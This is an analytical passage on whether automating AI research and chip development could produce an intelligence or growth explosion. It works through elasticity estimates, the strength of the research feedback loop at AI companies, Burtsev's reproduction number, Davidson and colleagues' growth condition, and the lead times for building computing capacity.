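The estimate of σ uses data on pay, staff numbers, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, and σ was estimated at 2.58. On this evidence, a software-only explosion is at least possible.

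Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. The leading models grew enormously over those years, so a researcher might learn little about the models of 2024 from an experiment that was informative in 2016. Experiments near the size of the leading models became more expensive relative to pay, even though computation got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

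The two estimates imply opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power most companies used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their result for large experiments badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data but is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, yet when they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

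Supporters of a software-only explosion can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. Whitfill and Wu include a version of this reply in their model. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same chips. A fixed advantage gives a single boost and leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. But AI might keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments. If the number of useful experiments per chip doubled whenever software doubled, experiments would keep pace with researchers, and the original condition that β is below λ would apply again, even if σ were zero.

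Fixed hardware would also stop the leading models from growing in computing power, so experiments near their size would no longer require more and more compute. This would remove one of the pressures in the historical data. But if σ is below 1, a constant number of experiments would still limit what any number of researchers could achieve. The reply therefore depends mainly on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

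### Algorithms that pay off mainly at large scale

Work by Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on small experiments. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much more computation a model needed to perform equally well without the modern version of a component.

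Gundlach and colleagues found that most components made less than a twofold difference to a model's efficiency. Together, the changes they tested made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one with an LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. After adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, such as better training data, they still got less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

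Comparing designs across different amounts of computation revealed much of the missing gain. The Transformer, which replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The trend implies 352 times at 2023 computing budgets. A better way of dividing computation between larger models and more training text adds a 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. With the smaller improvements, the total comes to about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total.

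Some of the algorithmic progress researchers have recorded may therefore have come from running the same algorithms on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers of one design, trained with more computing power every year. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler modern Transformer.

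If chips stopped accumulating, this part of the progress would stop. Estimates of r that credit all the progress to researchers would be too high. AI researchers might also overlook the best new algorithms, because an algorithm that greatly improves large models can look mediocre in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power may slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the gains from using them.

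Their total rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model they trained had about 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. If the measured difference between how LSTMs and Transformers improve with scale is off by 25 percent, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even if the results at the scale of the experiments are exactly right. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these checks, but the size of the gain varied widely. Their study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

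Gains on a fixed task are a better guide to what software can do without larger models. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain this gain. It was also much larger than the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a 700-fold gain on a fixed target is hard to reconcile with the view that algorithms improve only when models get bigger. It does not show that researchers could have found those improvements without the growing supply of chips for experiments.

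Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithms that work best at large scale can support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. The argument against is that holding chips fixed would cut off a major source of past gains. An argument in favour is that by the time AI can do all software research, companies may own far more computing power than they used in 2023, so a new algorithm of this kind could deliver its full gain at once. AI researchers would still have to recognise it, either from small tests or by using a large part of the fixed computing supply on a few big ones.

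## How strong the AI research loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues use figures about AI companies to estimate how much an improvement in today's models helps improve later ones. These figures give more direct evidence about AI research than chess programs and image classifiers do. They tentatively conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but that it is getting stronger.

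### A threshold of 15 percent a point

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The strength of the loop is the product of three factors:

- The return to research is r from the previous section, here the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
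- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when models gain one ECI point. Nobody has measured it properly.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

Research effort here combines people, AI systems that do research, and computing power for experiments, each weighted by what companies spend on it. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power. It depends on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training computation. That may be wrong if algorithms help mainly at large scale.

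Suppose a new model scores one point higher and this raises research effort by 15.4 percent. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually rises by 15.4 percent too, which adds 6.5 × 0.154 = 1 point to later models, as much as the original gain. If a point adds more than about 15 percent to research effort, successive rounds of gains grow and the acceleration sustains itself, whereas the rounds shrink if it adds less.

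To see which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. In February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. The comparison is loose because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

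At 9 percent, a gain of one point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. This sum is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formula. So a loop below the threshold can still more than double the effect of an outside improvement.

### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. The calculations in the rest of this passage use their formula with other inputs and are not theirs.

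With continuous compounding, reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain in research effort. The true gain could therefore be almost three times the staff's estimate of four without changing the conclusion. The conclusion depends much more on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that include 2.5-fold and 3-fold for pretraining, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

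| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 3-fold |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a fourfold gain would already put Anthropic above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, the threshold would be 11 percent, slightly above the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

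An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the recent response would be 17 percent a point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Why the fourfold gain is probably too high

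The staff were judging how much more they themselves got done, but people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people have a weight of one third in research effort, quadrupling their productivity raises effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The weight is a guess, since the estimate covers the cost of training and not all research spending, but any weight below 1 gives a figure lower than 9 percent.

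People also tend to think about speed when asked about productivity. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, tried to separate speed from value. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

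The median gain was threefold for speed but only 1.4- to twofold for value, depending on the question. METR attributes this to AI making some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would have taken far longer without AI. Value is closer than speed to research effort as defined in the model. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, before allowing for the other inputs.

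METR has doubts about the value figures too. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and it found many of the other respondents through its own contacts. Its own employees, who know its earlier research on this kind of error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

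The earlier research was a randomised trial in early 2025 with sixteen experienced software developers. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI. The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average.

That result is too old to describe current tools. METR's follow-up, as reported by Dubach, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part before needed 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial may well understate the gain. METR (2026) hopes to reduce this problem with shorter, more intensive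 experiments. The surveys, by contrast, probably overstate the gain.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside AI companies, because public benchmarks cannot show it. Most of that evidence is self-reported. By mid-2026, Claude was writing about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In November 2026, Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* gave Anthropic's latest figure as 90 percent. Cunningham and colleagues add that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

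These figures are a poor measure of research effort. AI can write more lines than a person would for the same job, and somebody still has to check them. Anthropic reported that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, making that instant can at most double what the engineer gets done.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days,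 with people still directing the work. People had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully.

In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run. If it is typical, running more agents on the same problem quickly stops helping, and the loop depends on making each agent better.

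### A measured acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic also tracks its overall pace of development, because its safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI speeds up development by a certain amount. On 1 September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, the company judged that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI and described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers.

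METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review, followed in November. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

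This fits with Anthropic's September finding better than it first seems. If AI caused between half and all of the acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. That is below two, but the upper end of the confidence interval is well above two. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the next system card, for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's estimate there was 1.88, but 32 of 100 repeated estimates came out at two or more, so he argues that the company could not confidently place itself below the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects such an acceleration.

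Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. The company's measured pace had not doubled. Some of this gap may exist because recent work has yet to show up in finished models, but the gap is another reason to distrust the fourfold figure as a measure of research effort.

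A doubling in the pace of progress would not by itself prove that the loop can sustain an acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.47 eventually makes progress 1.9 times as fast as it would be with no loop, and progress then settles at that rate. (Again, this calculation is not theirs.)

Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including what is driving the speed-up. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

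### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next model. The denominator, σ (sigma), measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. When progress is measured by algorithmic efficiency, the ratio is the same quantity as the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors, which was 0.56 for Anthropic.

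With a at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the company then starts reviewing AI-written code faster and χ rises to 0.8, the number rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold, even though the company hasn't built a more capable model.

A company that hires more people or buys more chips makes more improvements each year, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner. In Burtsev's model the two effects cancel, so the speed of progress does not appear in the formula.

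A company can cross the threshold without noticing, because an improvement helps research only after it is built into a new model that researchers use. If this takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.1, an extra gain in capability grows by at most 10 percent per cycle and takes more than three and a half years to double. Benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal such a slow change early on. At a reproduction number of 2, the same gain could double every six months.

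Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which capability rises from 0 today towards a fixed limit of 1. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and sets the pace so that AI without feedback would reach human level in 24 years. The peak values in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence |
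|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With weak self-amplification, the number starts at 0.75, barely passes 1 and falls below it again well before AI reaches human level. Feedback still nearly halves the time to human level. Much of that effect must come from feedback while the number is below 1, so crossing 1 matters less here than the name "criticality" suggests. None of the dates is a forecast. Burtsev says no direct measurements establish how strong the feedback is or how fast progress gets harder.

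In all these runs the number eventually falls, because improvements become harder to find near the limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a burst of progress could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and however much AI improves it, training can't become more than twice as efficient as it was originally. A new architecture or training method could make further progress possible and start another burst.

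Measurements at one company can also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, but each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. By Burtsev's method, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The redactions that make METR's assessment hard to check may also reduce this spread of improvements, since they keep rivals from copying whatever made Anthropic faster.

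## Automating hardware as well as software

How much work AI can do depends on how many chips there are, how much computation each chip performs, and how much computation each AI worker needs. Software research improves only the last. If AI also designs better chips and helps make more of them, all three can improve together, and a feedback loop that would fade if only software improved may keep going.

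### Three loops and their odds

In their Forethought note, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds machines TSMC uses). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips. For each loop, they estimate the returns r, the number of times the result doubles when the total effort behind it doubles, and then judge how likely the loop is to sustain an acceleration by itself.

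| Loop | Returns r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

Historically, each doubling of the total input to hardware research came with about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys, so the estimate of r for chip technology starts at 5. Davidson and colleagues then adjust it several times. AI research can replace only human thinking, which they assume to be 60 percent of the input, so r falls to 3. Better chips let a company train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. They cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, then cut it again by an unstated amount because experts argue that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.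 Most of these adjustments are guesses, but the estimate would have to be four times too high for the true r to be 1.

The case for chip production relies less on data. If machines could do all the work of building chip factories, twice as many machines could build twice as many factories in the same time. That would make r equal to 1 even without better designs, and better robots would raise it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

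All three probabilities assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they exclude regulation and other human obstacles. The 80 percent is therefore the chance that chip production would accelerate if robots could build the factories, which they cannot do today. The chip production loop has the highest probability of the three, but it also needs the most automation before it can start.

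When several loops run together, their r values add up, so loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can still accelerate as a group. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops. Both figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the loops share some weaknesses. For instance, all three would suffer if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough alone would already be 82.5 percent.

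### The condition for the whole economy

Adding up r in this way works only if AI does all of the research. In their NBER paper, Davidson and colleagues (a different team, consisting of Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek) allow for partial automation and include the rest of the economy. Korinek has since moved to the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if

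fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- fY, fS, fH and fA are the automated fractions, the shares of tasks that AI does instead of people. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for research that improves the quality of chips, and A for all other research, which raises TFP.
- βS, βH and βA measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research. Their values are about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research. Here 1/β is the same thing as r.
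- α is the capital share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, put the labour share at 0.6.

The formula is easier to understand if one follows a 1 percent increase in AI labour around the economy.

1. AI does a fraction fS of software research, so research effort there rises by fS percent. Software eventually improves by fS/βS percent.
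2. In the same way, chips eventually get better by fH/βH percent.
3. Other research raises TFP by fA/βA percent. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, and this multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α).
4. In the production of goods and services, effective labour rises by fY percent. Once the stock of machines has caught up, output rises by fY percent too.
5. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips, so the number of chips rises by the same percentage as output in steps 3 and 4.

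AI labour equals software quality times chip quality times the number of chips. For small changes, the percentage changes in these three factors therefore add together, and their sum is the left side of the condition. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, successive rounds of gains grow if the sum is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

With the paper's values, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

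and one can work out by hand how much automation each case requires. The last column of the table is not from the paper. It lowers the weight of hardware research from 5 to 3, as in the Forethought note, on the assumption that AI replaces only the human thinking in it.

| What AI automates | Sum | Fraction needed | Fraction needed if hardware counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | fS | 100%, exactly on the threshold | 100%, exactly on the threshold |
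| Hardware research only | 5fH | 20% | 33% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 6f | 17% | 25% |
| All four sectors equally | 7.54f | 13% | 18% |
| Production and other research equally, no AI research | 1.54f | 65% | 65% |
| Other research only | 0.54fA | Not possible | Not possible |

If AI did all software research and nothing else, the sum would be 1, and software would improve at a steady exponential rate. This result depends on the value of βS, which nobody knows well. The slides open with a much more dramatic claim from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), that automating AI research is enough to set off intense feedback loops.

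That uncertainty matters less once other sectors are included, because a little automation there could make up the shortfall if the software loop isn't self-sustaining. For the chess program Stockfish, r was 0.825. If AI software behaved the same way, fully automating software research would leave the total 0.175 short of the threshold, and AI could close that gap by doing about 2.7 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors. Even if r were only 0.5, 7.6 percent would be enough.

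### Why the thresholds are so low

Thirteen percent looks too low to many people, since machines took over far more than 13 percent of farm work long ago. The slides include a version of this objection, which is that tractors produced more food, which could feed more people, who could design better tractors, yet no explosion followed. Davidson and colleagues answer that diminishing returns are less severe in software and hardware than in the rest of the economy, and that there may be limits their model does not include. They also suggest, less convincingly, that the economy may have been on its way to an explosion. A simpler answer is that birth rates fell, which broke the loop for people but would not affect AI workers.

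The low threshold also depends on the model's use of a Cobb-Douglas function to combine human and AI labour. In this function, more of one input can always make up for a lack of another, at a diminishing rate. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks in a sector and the amount of AI labour rises a thousandfold, effective labour rises about 2.5-fold, even though people do the other 87 percent as slowly as before. If some of those human tasks limit total output, the gain could be far smaller. In their column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues call such bottlenecks important, but they also find that automating new tasks quickly enough can overcome them.

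Growth would speed up well before the threshold. According to the column, automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and this is more than half of the automation needed for an explosion. Growth responds so sharply because each gain leads to further gains. With 4 percent automation in every sector, the sum is 0.3, and an initial gain of 1 percent in AI labour grows to 1.4 percent. The same initial gain grows to 2.5 percent with 8 percent automation and to about 10 percent with 12 percent automation. An economy slightly below the threshold could therefore grow very fast without being explosive in the paper's sense.

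### Why chip research counts five times as much as software research

The weight of 5 comes from Moore's law. Research effort rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, which is a little more than four doublings. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Software, with a β of about 1, doubles only about once for each doubling of effort.

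If AI does 20 percent of hardware research, the threshold for hardware alone, and the amount of AI labour rises a thousandfold, research effort rises about fourfold. Those two doublings of effort bring ten doublings in chip quality, so chips become about a thousand times better and AI labour rises a thousandfold again. The same increase in research effort would make software only four times better.

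According to the column, automating hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating the production of final goods. The paper's condition gives a factor of five, since hardware research has a weight of 5 and production a weight of 1. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and other research (5 to 0.54), so the column's figure may come from that comparison instead.

A weight of 5 is justified only if chips keep responding to research as they did during Moore's law. The appendix to the slides reports no sign that diminishing returns in this field have become steeper over time, whereas the Forethought note lowers r to account for an expected fall. The record also doesn't establish that another thousandfold improvement is physically possible.

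Transistor density is also a narrow measure of the hardware that AI needs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026. If AI halved the cost of every component except memory, and memory's cost stayed the same, the total would fall by only about a sixth. Hardware research includes research on memory, but rapid past progress in one component doesn't guarantee equally rapid progress in the whole machine.

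### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and a singularity occurs within six years.

Because of this condition, a little automation outside software makes a large difference. Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum, and 5 percent automation elsewhere adds 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. Without that 5 percent, the economy would be at the threshold and never reach a singularity.

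How soon a singularity arrives depends on how far the sum is above 1 and how fast progress is at the start. Suppose the first doubling of AI labour takes a year. If each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. At 95 percent they take 20 years, and at 99 percent a century. Davidson and colleagues say in the column that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach a singularity.

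A singularity after six years means that, if the model's assumptions held throughout, growth would exceed every finite level before the six years were over. As with any singularity, the equations would stop applying before then, and they do not show when that would happen or how growth would behave afterwards. The six years start only when AI can do all software research, so the simulation does not predict a calendar date.

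Growth could look ordinary in the early years. In the simplest formula with a singularity after six years, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If output growth started at 3 percent a year, it would reach 6 percent after three years and 18 percent after five, and it would pass 30 percent only after 5.4 years. These figures are an illustration, not the output of the simulation. The model is least believable in the last few months, when most of the acceleration comes, because chip factories and power stations would have to multiply faster than anyone knows how to build them.

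### How long each loop takes

According to the slides, the model leaves out, among other things, the time it takes to build things and the costs of expanding the capital stock quickly. These omissions matter little for software, which can change within weeks, but a better chip design increases AI labour only after a factory makes the chips and a data centre with enough electricity installs them.

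Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates how long an AI company must wait for more computing power, depending on how much it wants to spend.

| What the company needs | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
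| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the waiting time. At the time, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

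The waiting times can be shortened. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual one or two years. AI could help plan construction, and robots could speed it up. But some steps are hard to hurry. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs more time to install them and to get most of its chips to work.

By late 2026, the predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived. In October, Epoch AI reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That was well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown after 2024. There are small signs of strain. For example, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies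 were late in delivering capacity.

The speed of a feedback loop can matter as much as its strength. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a round of the software loop takes two months and returns 80 percent of each gain, while a round of the chip loop takes three years and returns 200 percent. A 1 percent gain in software grows to almost 4 percent within a year but never exceeds 5 percent. A 1 percent gain in chips grows to only 3 percent after three years, but reaches 7 percent after six and 15 percent after nine. The software loop would therefore look more powerful after two years, even though the chip loop would have produced the larger gain by year ten.

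The faster each of the three loops is, the less likely it is to sustain accelerating progress. Software can accelerate first, but it may soon run out of possible improvements. Chip technology is slower and also has physical limits. Chip production is the slowest because it requires building factories, but Davidson and colleagues see a lot of room for acceleration before it runs out of raw materials. A takeoff could therefore begin with a burst of software progress that fades while the first AI-designed factories are still under construction.

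Recent growth in hardware has come from both better chips and more of them. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, while a system planned for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000, each about eight times as fast. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Measured in doublings, somewhat more than half of the increase comes from using more chips. Part of the gain in speed comes from putting two pieces of silicon into each chip package, so better design accounts for less than the full eightfold gain.

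### The loop through money

In the model, a fixed share of output pays for hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the same loop from a company's point of view. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do the work of a knowledge worker, it could generate $20 or even $200 an hour in revenue. Chip production would then become a global priority and attract trillions of dollars, and revenue from the new chips would pay for more chips.

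At $20 an hour, each hour of work would pay for ten more hours of chip time. If the loop worked, this margin would shrink, because companies would add hundreds of millions of AI workers and compete with each other, pushing the price of the work towards the cost of running the chips. The loop can continue at lower prices only if customers keep finding uses for much more of the work. It also requires AI that can do a whole job, since an employer won't pay a full wage for a system that needs a person working alongside it.

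Part of this loop already exists. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was 39 percent higher, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Google had more demand for its data centres than it could satisfy. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. For now, a lack of customers does not seem to be holding the loop back.

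But revenue from AI does not yet pay for the expansion. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of 2026, these companies invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion in cash from all their operations, according to the Turkish finance article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Investment had risen by 93 percent in a year, but cash from operations by only 24 percent. Much of that cash comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after they published their results.

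Sceptics object that investment cannot outgrow the economy for long. The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If spending kept rising by 84 percent a year, it would pass $15 trillion in five years and reach $96 trillion in eight, approaching the world's current annual output. Long before then, either investment would have to grow more slowly or output would have to grow faster.

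This is a strong objection to extending the recent trend in chips, but a weaker one to the condition for explosive growth, which assumes that hardware takes a fixed share of output and so doesn't need investment to grow faster than the economy. The objection applies more strongly to the six-year simulation, because Davidson and colleagues calibrated it to recent AI progress, which took place while AI's share of investment was rising steeply. Once that share levels off, the number of chips can grow only as fast as output, and the starting pace may be slower than the trends suggest.

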